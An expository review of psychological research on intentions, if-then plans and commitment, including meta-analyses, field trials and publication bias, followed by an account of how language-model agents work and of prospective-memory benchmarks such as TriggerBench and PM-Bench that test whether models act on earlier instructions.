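# Implementation intentions, public commitment and self-consistency: the human evidence and its bearing on AI agents

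## Background: statements, later behavior, and how a language-model agent works

People state goals and plans, predict their own behavior in surveys, take sides in arguments and make promises. Social psychologists have long studied whether such statements change what people do later, and have proposed several mechanisms. An implementation intention is a plan that ties an action to a cue, such as "if situation Y arises, then I will do Z". A public commitment is a stated position, plan or promise that other people know about. Self-consistency is the tendency to bring later acts and opinions into line with earlier ones. The same question now arises for language-model agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by producing text, because they also produce plans, predictions and promises before they act.

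### The gap between intending and doing

The simplest case is a person who states an intention. In *Intention—Behavior Relations* (2002), the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled ten earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) on how well intentions predict later behavior. The data came from 422 studies and 82,107 people, according to *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015). The average correlation was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in behavior that is associated with variation in intention, here 28%. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports a lower average of 0.42 across 465 studies, and 0.22 in the subset that accounted for past behavior. Intentions therefore predict behavior partly because people tend to keep doing what they did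 before.

The gap between intention and behavior consists mostly of people who meant to act and didn't. Sheeran sorted participants in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Prestwich and colleagues report that the median share of intenders who failed to act was 47%, while the median share of non-intenders who acted was 7%.

None of this shows that intentions cause behavior. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign some people to a treatment that raises their intentions, then compare their behavior with that of the others. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 experiments that had done so. On average, the treatments raised intention by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

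The experimental effects relate behavior to the treatment, while ordinary correlations relate it to intention itself. Comparing them therefore shows less than it seems to, though psychologists often present the difference as a steep loss between correlation and cause. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022), for instance, compares experimental effects of 0.08 to 0.18, converted to correlations, with ordinary correlations of 0.40 to 0.48. If intention caused behavior at the full strength of Sheeran's correlation of 0.53, raising intention by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behavior by about 0.35 standard deviations, almost exactly what the experiments found.

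Two findings give better grounds for doubt. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments in which intention hardly changed (d = 0.07), and behavior still rose by d = 0.20. Treatments evidently affect behavior in other ways too, so the 0.36 cannot all be due to intention. In a separate meta-analysis of 11 experiments on physical activity, which Conner and Norman's 2025 review describes, a rise of 0.45 in intention led to a rise of only 0.15 in behavior.

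People who fail to act on an intention often give ordinary reasons. In one study that Prestwich and colleagues cite, 70% of participants who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so said they forgot. In another, 45% of those who had not exercised as intended said they were too busy. People can forget an intention within seconds. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy adults forgot an intended action after five seconds, and 24% did when their attention was divided. These were failures of prospective memory, the ability to remember, without a prompt, to carry out an intended action at the right moment. Intentions also change before the time comes to act. Across seven studies of physical activity, intention and behavior correlated at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at 0.27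 among those whose intentions did not.

### Reading the effect sizes

By the usual convention, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The overlap between the groups is easier to picture than these labels. If scores in both groups follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread, d alone determines the percentage of controls that the average treated person outscores, and the chance that a randomly chosen treated person outscores a randomly chosen control. With no effect, both figures are 50%.

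| d | Controls whom the average treated person outscores | Chance that a random treated person outscores a random control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56% | 54% |
| 0.24 | just under 60% | 57% |
| 0.36 | 64% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 74% | 68% |

The bottom row is the average that a well-known meta-analysis reported for if-then plans. For a yes-or-no act, such as turning up for a screening appointment, the practical gain also depends on how many people would have acted anyway. If people act once a normally distributed inclination passes some threshold, a shift of 0.24 standard deviations raises the share who act from 50% to just under 60%, but from 10% to only about 15%.

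Published effects also tend to be too large because of publication bias. Journals have preferred statistically significant results that support the hypothesis, and researchers have often left other results unpublished or tried several analyses until one was significant. A small study reaches significance only if it happens to find a large effect, so a meta-analysis of published studies overestimates the effect too. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. In a Registered Report, the journal also decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. Preregistration by itself may achieve less. *Preregistration in practice* compared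 193 preregistered studies with 193 related ones and found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects among the preregistered studies. In a multi-laboratory replication, many laboratories run the same procedure, usually preregistered, and pool their data, which gives a far larger sample than any of them could collect alone.

It is hard to know how far to discount an older effect. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half (49%) replicated, and the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some of that shrinkage is to be expected because only positive findings were retested. Another team had compared meta-analyses with multi-laboratory replications for 15 psychological effects and found that the meta-analytic estimates were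 about three times as large. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, doubted that publication bias could explain all of this difference. As a worst-case correction, they excluded every significant result in the expected direction. The remaining average still exceeded the replication's in 62% of the meta-analyses they could test this way. They suspect that standardized materials suit some populations poorly. The two kinds of estimate are correlated (0.72), so a large meta-analytic effect probably marks one of the stronger phenomena, though it is a poor guide to the exact size.

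### Kinds of statement

An intention is one of several kinds of statement that might change what a person does next. A goal, or goal intention, names an outcome, such as "I intend to get fit." In most studies of the intention-behavior gap, people are asked about something narrower, such as exercising five times a week, but this still doesn't specify when and where they will start. An if-then plan specifies in advance when or where to start, for example "If it is seven on Monday morning, then I will run for 20 minutes."

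People can predict what they will do without resolving to do it. A smoker may sincerely intend to quit but, if a friend asks, predict failure. Psychologists have nevertheless tested whether merely asking people about a behavior beforehand changes it, and they call such a change the question-behavior effect.

Once someone has taken a position by signing a petition, giving an answer or picking an option, that position may influence their later choices. Two theories offer rival accounts of why. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people feel discomfort when their acts and beliefs conflict, and that this discomfort pushes them to change one or the other. Self-perception theory holds that people infer their own attitudes from what they have done, much as they would infer a stranger's, and it doesn't assume any discomfort.

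A promise is made to other people, who can remember it, rely on it and complain if it is broken. A sentence such as "I'll send you the draft on Friday" can be both a promise and a plan with a rough time cue. But the mechanisms proposed for promises and plans differ, so an experiment showing that if-then plans work gives little reason to expect the same of promises.

### How a language-model agent works

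A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, first using huge amounts of existing text and then by reinforcing some kinds of output over others. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a conversation does not change them.

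All information specific to the current task must therefore come from the context window, the text a model can read when it produces its next output. This text includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the model's own earlier outputs. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Later outputs can draw on that reasoning like any other text in the window, but some systems delete it once the answer is complete.

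To make an agent, a developer puts the model in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a request to open a file or search the web. The surrounding program carries out the request and appends the result to the context window, and the model runs again. A long task may take hundreds of these steps, and the text can outgrow the window. The program then drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. Many agents also have a memory file, where the program saves notes that the model outputs. In a later session, the program reads them back into the context window.

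Suppose that an agent repairing some software outputs, at its third step, "I will run the tests before every change." This sentence can affect step 200 in only a few ways:

- It is still in the context window, word for word or in a summary, and shifts the probabilities of what comes next. The influence of a model's own earlier outputs, still in its context window, on its later ones goes by the name of self-conditioning.
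- The program saved it to memory and has retrieved it. A note that sits in a file and never returns to the window does nothing.
- The surrounding software enforces it. If the program rejects any change that lacks a passing test, the agent has to comply even when no trace of the sentence remains in the window.
- A developer has trained the model on records that include it, so that the sentence, along with a great many others, has shaped the weights. This normally happens between one version of a model and the next, well outside the span of a single task.

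Someone else who read the statement, such as a user, might also remind the agent of it at step 150, but the reminder arrives as new text in the context window. If the statement has taken none of these routes, the agent at step 200 is in the same position as one that never produced it. By contrast, a person who loses a written plan may still remember it and feel bound by it.

### Three questions for judging a parallel

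An agent that outputs a plan and then follows it resembles a person who does the same. Three questions help show how far the resemblance goes.

To test whether a statement's effect depends on its remaining in view, a researcher can stop an agent halfway, delete the statement from its context window, and compare how it continues with how an unaltered copy does. The deletion has to be thorough, because later text may repeat the statement or already reflect its influence. If the effect then disappears, it depended on the text in the context window, and nothing in the agent corresponded to a resolve that outlasts that text. Such tests are cleaner than anything possible with people, because the researcher can restart the agent from the same point as often as needed, with and without the statement. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026) criticizes research on the intention-behavior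 gap for mostly comparing different people with one another, which may not show how one person's intentions and actions vary together over time.

A researcher can test whether it matters whose statement it is by keeping the wording and changing the source, either moving the sentence into the user's message or attributing it to another model. Dissonance and self-perception theories are about a person's own acts; I learn nothing about my own attitudes from a stranger's signature on a petition. If an agent follows a plan equally closely whoever supplied it, ordinary instruction-following is enough to explain the result. A difference between sources would be more interesting but not conclusive, since training can teach a model to treat text marked as its own differently from text marked as a user's.

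*Does the human explanation need a feeling, a reputation or a lasting self?* The theory answers this without an experiment on the agent. Dissonance requires discomfort. A promise has force partly because the person who made it expects to meet the same people again and expects them to remember it. Self-perception requires someone who carries a conclusion about themselves from one occasion to the next. The standard account of if-then plans requires only an easily noticed cue and a response linked to it, so these plans are more likely to have a working counterpart in software. Whether language models have anything like feelings is an open question, but the comparison can be made without settling it. If an agent shifts its stated attitude just as a person under dissonance would, the shift could come from something like discomfort or simply from the text in its context window, and a researcher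 could not tell which from the shift alone.

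## If-then plans in people

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed if-then plans, or implementation intentions, in 1993. The idea grew out of his earlier work with Heinz Heckhausen, which separated choosing a goal from carrying it out. People choose a goal by weighing how desirable and feasible it is, but carrying it out brings other problems, such as spotting an opportunity before it passes.

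### From cue to response

Gollwitzer and Oettingen, in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, give the example of someone who wants to eat healthily and is ordering in a restaurant. If she has decided only "I intend to eat healthy food," then when the waiter arrives she has to notice that this is a chance to act on her goal, work out which dish would count, and choose it over one she would enjoy more. If she has planned "When the waiter takes my order, I will ask for a low-fat meal," she has already done most of that work. According to the theory, the waiter's arrival is enough to trigger the request.

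She forms the plan in one deliberate act, by picking a cue and a response and joining them in a sentence. Habits also tie situations to actions, but only after many repetitions. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), in *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, proposed that a single mental act can create a strong tie of the same kind. The cue can be a time, a place, another person's words or a feeling, and the response can be a thought or a movement. In one study, the plan "If a distraction comes up, then I will ignore it" helped children aged five to eight more than simply intending to ignore distractions.

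Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran describe the usual experiment in *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*. One group receives only information about a task, such as a math test. A second group forms the goal of doing well. A third forms the same goal and adds a plan, such as moving on to the next problem immediately after solving one. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the plan's effect, because both have the goal.

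The first predicted effect is that the cue becomes easier to notice. Prestwich and colleagues describe an experiment by Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Midden (1999) in which everyone could collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half the participants planned how to collect it, and the other half planned how to spend it. Everyone then did a word-recognition task that seemed unrelated. People who had planned how to collect the coupon recognized words about the route, such as "corridor," faster than the others. Later, 80% of them collected it, compared with 50% of the others. Since both groups had made a plan, the extra thinking that planning involves cannot explain the difference.

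A planned cue can also attract attention when a person is busy with something else. Achtziger and colleagues played different words into each ear and asked participants to repeat only the words from one ear while switching off a light. Words from a participant's own plan disrupted both tasks when they came through the ear the participant was trying to ignore.

The next step is the link from cue to response. Webb and Sheeran repeated the coupon study but flashed a word about the location just before some of the words in the recognition task, too briefly for participants to read it. The flashed word sped up recognition of "collect" more in people with a plan than in people with only the goal, and 64% of the planners collected the coupon, against 39% of the others. Planning seems to involve more than simple association, though. Papies and colleagues trained some participants to associate a cue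 with a behavior without having them make a plan. This worked as well as planning on the same day, but when everyone returned a week later and received the same goal again, the planners did better.

An if-then plan should also make the response start quickly and with little deliberation. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked 60 male students to argue against a man making xenophobic remarks on video. All of them had first watched the video and marked good moments to object, and a third also told themselves "I will speak up here!" at each one. These students later spoke up an average of 4.8 seconds from the moments they had marked, compared with 6.0 seconds for the others. In other experiments, people planned to press a button especially fast whenever the number 3 appeared. They did so even while memorizing material or tracking a moving target, and making the second task harder did not remove the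 advantage.

Bayer and colleagues tested whether people need to be aware of the cue. An experimenter insulted the participants, and some of them planned to tell her how unfriendly she was as soon as they saw her again. Her face then appeared on a screen for a hundredth of a second, hidden by a pattern. Afterwards, those who had made this plan read negative adjectives faster and positive ones more slowly, while people who had only the goal of complaining showed no such change. The result shows a readiness to think badly of the experimenter, but not that participants would have complained to her.

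The evidence is against the most obvious rival explanation, that making a plan makes people care more about the goal. Prestwich and colleagues report that planning raised the strength of people's intentions by only d = 0.10 across 13 studies, and their confidence in succeeding by the same amount across nine. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe a study in which researchers asked hospital patients going through opiate withdrawal to write a short résumé by the end of the day. Half planned when and where they would start writing, and the other half planned their lunch. In the first group 80% wrote the résumé, and in the second nobody did, although the two groups had said they were equally committed to the task.

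These experiments make the proposed mechanism plausible, but they support some steps better than others. The researchers assigned plans at random, so they can conclude that plans caused quicker recognition and more coupon collecting. They did not assign how noticeable the cue became, so their conclusion that noticing the cue led to collecting the coupon relies on a correlation, and something else could have caused both. Much of this work also comes from the people who developed the theory and their collaborators.

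### The holiday-report experiment

Gollwitzer and Brandstätter's 1997 paper also contains the best-known early test of plans in everyday life. A week before Christmas, an experimenter approached 86 students around the University of Munich, 43 men and 43 women, and told them he was studying how people spend their leisure time. They all agreed to report how they had spent Christmas Eve, and to write the report during the following two days, which are public holidays in Germany. They received no pay. Each took away a form and a stamped envelope, and a code allowed the researchers to match reports to groups without knowing anyone's name.

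Half of the students, chosen at random, also planned when and where they would start writing, such as right after church or at their father's desk, and wrote the plan down. They then pictured the moment and silently told themselves that they would write the report there.

Thirty-nine students sent a report, but three of them left off the code. Among the 17 identifiable planners, 12 (71%) wrote theirs within the two days, compared with 6 of the 19 identifiable controls (32%). Ten of those 12 planners wrote on the day they had chosen. On average, the planners wrote 2.3 days after Christmas Eve and the controls 7.7 days after. The postmarks showed a similar gap, so the planners had probably not just put a falsely early date on the form.

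The 71% and 32% leave out the students who never sent a report, who made up more than half the sample. If each group began with 43 students, 28% of all planners and 14% of all controls are known to have finished on time. The ratio is still about two to one, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in nine such experiments, so the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The two groups also did not differ reliably in how many reports they sent. The plan seems to have changed when students wrote, but there is little sign that it changed whether they wrote at all. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter took this as support for their theory, since it suggests that plans help people start at the chosen moment without making them keener to do the task. In a later chapter, however, Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe the planners as about three times as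 likely to write the report, which overstates the result.

Another study in the same paper found even larger differences, but it was not an experiment. Women at the university named one easy and one difficult project for the Christmas break, and said whether they had already decided when and where to begin each. They completed 62% of the difficult projects they had planned in this way and 22% of those they had not. For easy projects the figures were 84% and 78%. The students had chosen for themselves whether to plan, and those who did tended to consider the project more important and closer to completion. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, although they could adjust only for what they had measured.

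### From 94 tests to 642

Gollwitzer and Sheeran's (2006) meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.65. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, most of these tests compared people who made if-then plans with people who had formed the goal but made no such plan, so the effect was in addition to any effect of the goal itself.

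The tests were small, however, averaging fewer than a hundred people each, so publication bias could have inflated the average effect considerably. With 45 people in each group, a result is statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.42 or higher. According to a 2026 guide to if-then planning by the behavioral designer Yu-kai Chou, Gollwitzer and Sheeran checked for this bias by comparing published with unpublished studies, and found nearly identical averages of 0.65 and 0.67. That check has limited power to reveal bias, because researchers may be more willing to share their more successful unpublished studies.

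*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025; first published online in 2024) enlarged the sample to 642 tests. The overall average effect was d = 0.36, a little over half the 2006 figure. Average effects on thought processes, feelings and behavior ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, and the effect on behavior, measured in 301 tests, was the smallest.

This time the researchers found strong evidence of publication bias, and their two methods of correcting for it produced very different estimates. Trim-and-fill looks for a lopsided pattern in which small studies with weak results seem to be missing, adds imaginary studies to balance it and recalculates the average. This hardly changed the estimate, which was 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis fits many statistical models, including some in which significant results are more likely to be published, and gives more weight to the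 models that fit the data better. It put the average at 0.15, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.22, according to the glossary entry on implementation intentions at The Behavioral Scientist, an applied psychology website.

The lower estimate deserves more weight because trim-and-fill does not directly model the preference for significant results, which causes most of the publication bias. The lower estimate combines all outcomes, and behavior showed the weakest effects before any correction, so a corrected figure for behavior alone might be lower still. Even so, the stricter analysis left little doubt that the average effect is above zero.

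Sheeran and colleagues also examined which plans work best. Plans in if-then format had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.29 for plans that only specified details such as a time and place. Plans that people had rehearsed at least once averaged 0.45, and unrehearsed ones 0.33. Effects were also larger among people who strongly wanted to reach the goal. All three patterns fit the theory. The if-then wording should link the response more closely to the cue, rehearsal should strengthen that link, and a plan should do little for someone who doesn't want to reach the goal. But these are mostly comparisons between different studies, and researchers who require if-then wording may also supervise participants more closely or choose easier tasks.

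Whether people choose the cue themselves seems to matter less. Chou reports that the 2025 meta-analysis found no advantage for self-chosen cues, and that in a 2009 alcohol-reduction trial, plans supplied by the experimenter worked about as well as plans participants wrote.

Effect sizes vary widely across reviews of particular groups and behaviors. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) combined 42 studies with 12,957 children and found an average effect of g = 0.31, a measure almost identical to d. The review was a Registered Report, but that cannot remove publication bias from the studies it pooled. The Mental Elf, a website that summarizes mental health research, describes a review of people with mental health problems that found an effect of 0.99, but the margin of error, from 0.40 to 1.60, is too wide for the exact figure to be of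 much use.

The effect also depends on what people plan to do. *Do implementation intentions help to eat a healthy diet?*, a review of 23 studies by Adriaanse and colleagues, found a larger effect for plans to eat more healthy food (0.51) than for plans to eat less unhealthy food (0.29). *The effect of forming implementation intentions on alcohol consumption* (Cooke, McEwan and Norman, 2022) found a small reduction in weekly consumption and essentially no reduction in heavy drinking sessions. Plans to stop a habit may be less effective because the new response has to override an old one that the same cue already triggers.

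### Field trials

In most experiments in the meta-analyses, an experimenter explained the task and watched people write their plans. Governments and companies would more likely prompt people to plan through a letter, a phone call or a web page. Researchers have tested such prompts on much larger groups, often using official records to measure the outcome.

One early trial was unusually successful but quite small. Sheeran and Orbell (2000) sent questionnaires about cervical screening to women at a medical practice in rural England, and 114 returned them. Some questionnaires asked the woman to write down when, where and how she would make an appointment. Medical records showed who attended within three months.

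Nickerson and Rogers (2010) studied 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. In the days before the vote, callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, and then what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Others received no call. Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied 3,272 employees of a company that offered free flu shots at work. Everyone received a letter with the times and places of the clinics. Some letters also had a space to write the date of the planned visit, and others had a space for both the date and the time.

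The last column of the table converts each result into d, assuming, as before, that people act once their inclination passes a threshold.

| Trial | Act | Rate without a planning prompt | Gain from the prompt | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran and Orbell | Attending screening | 69% | 23 points | 0.91 |
| Milkman and colleagues, date and time | Getting a flu shot | 33.1% | 4.2 points | 0.11 |
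| Milkman and colleagues, date only | Getting a flu shot | 33.1% | 1.5 points (not significant) | 0.04 |
| Nickerson and Rogers | Voting | 42.9% | 0.9 points | 0.02 |

Writers on the voting trial often quote a gain of 4.1 points instead of 0.9. The Behavioral Scientist explains that the larger number estimates the effect on people whom the callers reached. Dividing 0.9 by 4.1 suggests that they reached only about a fifth of the people on their list. A campaign needs the 0.9 to predict what a round of calls will achieve, but the 4.1 is more useful for understanding what planning does to a person. It corresponds to a d of about 0.1, similar to the effect of the better flu letter.

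Screening, voting and vaccination are single acts, but Carrera and colleagues (2018) tested planning for a repeated behavior, with 877 members of a private gym. Half chose dates and times for their visits over the next two weeks, while the other half recorded the days they had exercised in the previous two. Planning did not increase attendance, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out more than a small benefit. *Theory-Based Interventions Combining Mental Simulation and Planning Techniques to Improve Physical Activity* reports two randomized trials that also found no effect, even though participants combined planning with imagining their success.

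Kizilcec and colleagues (2020) tested planning and other psychological exercises on about 250,000 students in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Earlier trials in a few courses had led them to expect medium to large effects. Planning raised engagement in the first few weeks but did not raise the share of students who completed the course. This roughly fits the theory, since a plan for when to start studying doesn't help a student who finds the sixth week's material too hard.

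### Why the effects are smaller outside the laboratory

A planning prompt sent to a large population reaches many people who do not share the goal. The women in the screening trial were already highly motivated, and only half of those who received the questionnaire returned it. A company's employees include some who do not want a flu shot and others who would get one anyway. If a fifth of them wanted the shot but would otherwise have missed it, a gain of 4.2 points across the workforce would amount to 21 points in that group. Modest field results may therefore reflect large effects on a minority of people. But this cannot explain the result of the gym trial, where the participants had paid for membership, took the planning seriously and mostly believed that it would help them.

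Vague cues are another possible reason. In the flu trial, the letter that asked for a date and time did better than the one that asked only for a date, but with so few employees, the difference of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance. *Planning promotes regular studying* reports a trial in which 357 children received evening phone messages over 42 days asking them to plan when they would practice vocabulary. The prompts increased studying, and better plans were associated with more studying. This association is at most suggestive, because children may write better plans on days when they are more motivated. The gym members named exact times and still did not go more often, perhaps because a time in a calendar can be specific without being noticeable. People may not notice that it is six o'clock unless they look at a clock, but they will usually notice a waiter asking for their order.

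There is better evidence that some people in the comparison groups had already made plans. About two thirds of Gollwitzer and Brandstätter's students had decided when and where to start before anyone suggested it. In the voting trial, callers raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points among the people they reached in households with one eligible voter, but had no detectable effect in households with several. Nickerson and Rogers suggested that people who live with other voters tend to work out the details together, such as agreeing to go to the polls before work, so a prompt would give them nothing new. However, the researchers did not assign people to households, and those who live alone differ in other ways.

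Planning also tends to look more effective when participants report their own behavior. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review by Presseau and colleagues in which effect sizes for health behavior ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 on objective measures and from 0.19 to 0.77 on self-reports. People who have just written down a plan may be reluctant to admit that they ignored it. The large field trials mostly used records of attendance or voting, which avoid this inflation.

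Selective publication probably accounts for a good part of what remains. The bias-corrected estimate of 0.15 is close to the roughly 0.1 found among voters whom callers reached and employees who received the more specific letter. The match is loose because the trials covered single acts, while the meta-analysis covered everything from reaction times to diets. Still, a planning prompt for a one-time act could reasonably be expected to produce a gain of a few percentage points among the people it reaches. For exercise and other ongoing behaviors, the field evidence gives little reason to expect even that.

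### What planning can cost

Because an if-then plan makes its cue easier to notice, the cue can also distract people from other tasks. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe a study in which people planned to press certain keys when they saw the words "flower" and "insect." They then did a different task, judging whether strings of letters were words, and answered more slowly when one of the planned words appeared beside the string as a distraction. People who had intended to respond to the same words, but had made no if-then plan, did not slow down.

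A plan for one opportunity can also lead people to miss others. In an experiment by Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), participants listened to a story read fast and had to identify every five-letter word. All of them knew that the most common ones were "Laura" and "mouse," and some made if-then plans for those two. The planners responded better to "Laura" and "mouse" but worse to the other five-letter words, which counted just as much. In *Goal Implementation*, Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer attribute such losses to the same mechanisms that make plans useful. Masicampo and Baumeister (2012) found that people who had made a specific plan for an everyday goal could similarly be less likely to take a good opportunity that fell outside it.

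*More than planned* (Bieleke and colleagues, 2018) found that people with if-then plans also gave the planned response in situations that merely resembled the one they had planned for, and performed worse when the new situation called for a different response. An earlier study by Webb and Sheeran had found that planners noticed more of their cues without mistakenly responding to similar ones. The two results are compatible if people make this mistake only when the resemblance is close enough, but nobody has established how close it must be.

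How well a plan works depends on the quality of the response it specifies. Among the students who argued with the man on the video, those with a strong interest in the subject made more convincing arguments if they had planned when to speak, scoring 2.8 on a four-point scale against 2.3 for those without a plan. Students with little interest did worse with a plan, scoring 2.4 against 2.7. Gollwitzer and Brandstätter inferred that people who do not yet know how to reach a goal are better off staying flexible. However, they split the students by interest after finding no overall difference in quality, and each subgroup was small, so the finding needs support from other experiments.

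People who make if-then plans are not always stubborn, though. Legrand, Bieleke and colleagues (2017), in *Nothing Will Stop Me?*, made the planned action increasingly costly and found that planners cut back on it more than people who had only the goal. People can also plan for failure, with a sentence such as "If this approach has produced nothing after four weeks, then I will try another." According to Keller and colleagues, if-then plans help people give up a failing course of action. The plan still has to name a sign of failure that the person will recognize.

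Planning can also fail when people make several plans at once. Verhoeven and colleagues (2013) asked people to replace unhealthy snacks with healthy ones in the situations where they usually snacked. A single plan reduced unhealthy snacking, but several plans did not. In a second experiment, a single plan made the healthy alternative come to mind more readily than the usual snack when people encountered the cue, but several snacking plans did not. Extra plans about an unrelated matter did no harm, which suggests that the problem was interference between the snacking plans, not the number of plans in itself. Dalton and Spiller (2012) found that planning for many different goals could also discourage people, because working out the details showed them how hard it would be to fit everything in. When the researchers presented the same list of tasks as manageable, planning helped again.

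## If-then instructions in language-model agents

Tests of prospective memory are the closest equivalent to if-then plans in language models. Early in a conversation, a user tells the model to do something when a condition is met. Unrelated work follows, and the model has to act when the condition comes true, without being reminded.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,265 tests of this kind. One recalls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who left his cello in a taxi in 1999. A user mentions that a cello is in the trunk, talks about other things, and then writes that he has arrived. A good reply includes a reminder about the cello. Other tests involve deadlines, rules the user has laid down, interrupted tasks, and temporary shortcuts in code, such as a disabled login check that needs restoring before release.

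The researchers kept a test only if a strong model could solve it from the two relevant messages alone, and only if the last message by itself did not prompt the reminder. A failure on the full conversation therefore suggests that the messages in between interfered. For most conversations they also wrote a direct question, such as where the cello was.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Its rate of unprompted reminders fell from above 90% in the shortest conversations, which contained only the two relevant exchanges, to below 40% in the longest. GPT-4o gave the reminder 63% of the time in the benchmark's ordinary conversations, which averaged only 2,500 tokens, so much of the decline occurred well before the conversation became long. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model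 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, started with a higher reminder rate, but it still fell from 96% to 44%.

The information was in the context window throughout, and the model could use it when asked. The direct question mentions the cello, whereas "I've arrived" does not. This matters because a model draws on earlier text through a calculation called attention. It compares a numerical summary of the current position with one for every earlier position, and gives more weight to those that match. Positions can match in meaning, but repeated words make a match much easier.

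Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account. In three of their test types, more than 94% of the condition-cue pairs shared no content words. In tests of user-set rules, only 5% of pairs shared none, because someone who breaks a rule about Friday meetings will usually mention Fridays or meetings. Success on the rule tests stayed at around 90% even at 100,000 tokens. The rule tests differ from the others in more than vocabulary, so an experiment that changed only the wording would be more convincing.

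Search-based memory has the same weakness. Such a system stores past messages and, at each step, retrieves the ones most similar to the latest message. GPT-4.1 scored 60% overall when it could read the whole conversation, but 52% when it relied on a search-based system. It scored 62% with a system that kept selected facts permanently in the context window and so did not have to retrieve them at the right moment.

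### Asking for the reminder, and knowing when to stay silent

In most of these tests the user never asks for a reminder, so the model has to work out that there is something to do later, which is harder than carrying out a plan. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the user added a request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget." With that request, GPT-4.1's score rose from 57.4% to 100% on tests like the cello example, and from 31.5% to 80.6% in conversations of 40,000 tokens.

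The added sentence deliberately left out when or how the cue would appear, so it was closer to a goal intention than to an if-then plan. The improvement shows how much it helps to tell a model that it should act, but not whether naming the cue would help further.

An agent that constantly issues reminders would never miss one, so the researchers also wrote conversations in which the user had already dealt with the problem. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gave 98% of the needed reminders but correctly stayed silent in only 44% of the conversations that needed none. GPT-4o gave only 63% of the needed reminders but correctly stayed silent 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models remind by default. Reasoning itself is probably not the cause, because GPT-5.2 did just as badly at staying silent (43%) with reasoning switched off. An explicit request also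 lowered GPT-4.1's rate of correct silences on the cello-type tests from 82% to 73%.

Competing work also causes failures. When the message containing the cue also contained another request, GPT-4.1's success on the cello-type tests fell to 25%, or 60% if the user had explicitly requested the reminder. In another experiment, Qwen3-235B worked on a competition mathematics problem between the condition and the cue. It then gave the reminder about 76% of the time after problems that took about 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and about 40% after those that took 50,000. Among the longer attempts, it gave the reminder more often after solving the problem (47%) than after getting it wrong (38%). The researchers interpret this as a measure of spare reasoning capacity. An equally plausible explanation is that a failed attempt leaves more confusing text in the context window.

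### A simulated week

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests agents that must manage many intentions at once. It adapts Virtual Week, a board-game-like test of human prospective memory. The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene and picks an ordinary activity, such as pouring coffee. It can also carry out delayed tasks that are due, choosing them from a menu that includes decoys. Some cues appear in the scene, but others appear only if the agent checks a clock, an inbox or some other source. Some tasks change or lapse along the way.

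The score, called F1, penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + false alarms + missed tasks)

An agent that carries out eight of ten due tasks, along with four that are not due, scores 16 ÷ 22, or 73%. Eight models averaged 60.0% without support. The best kind of support, a reminder that the agent could choose to switch on, raised the average to 65.1%. Liu and Gabriel's abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but that model reached 79.1%, the highest of any single run.

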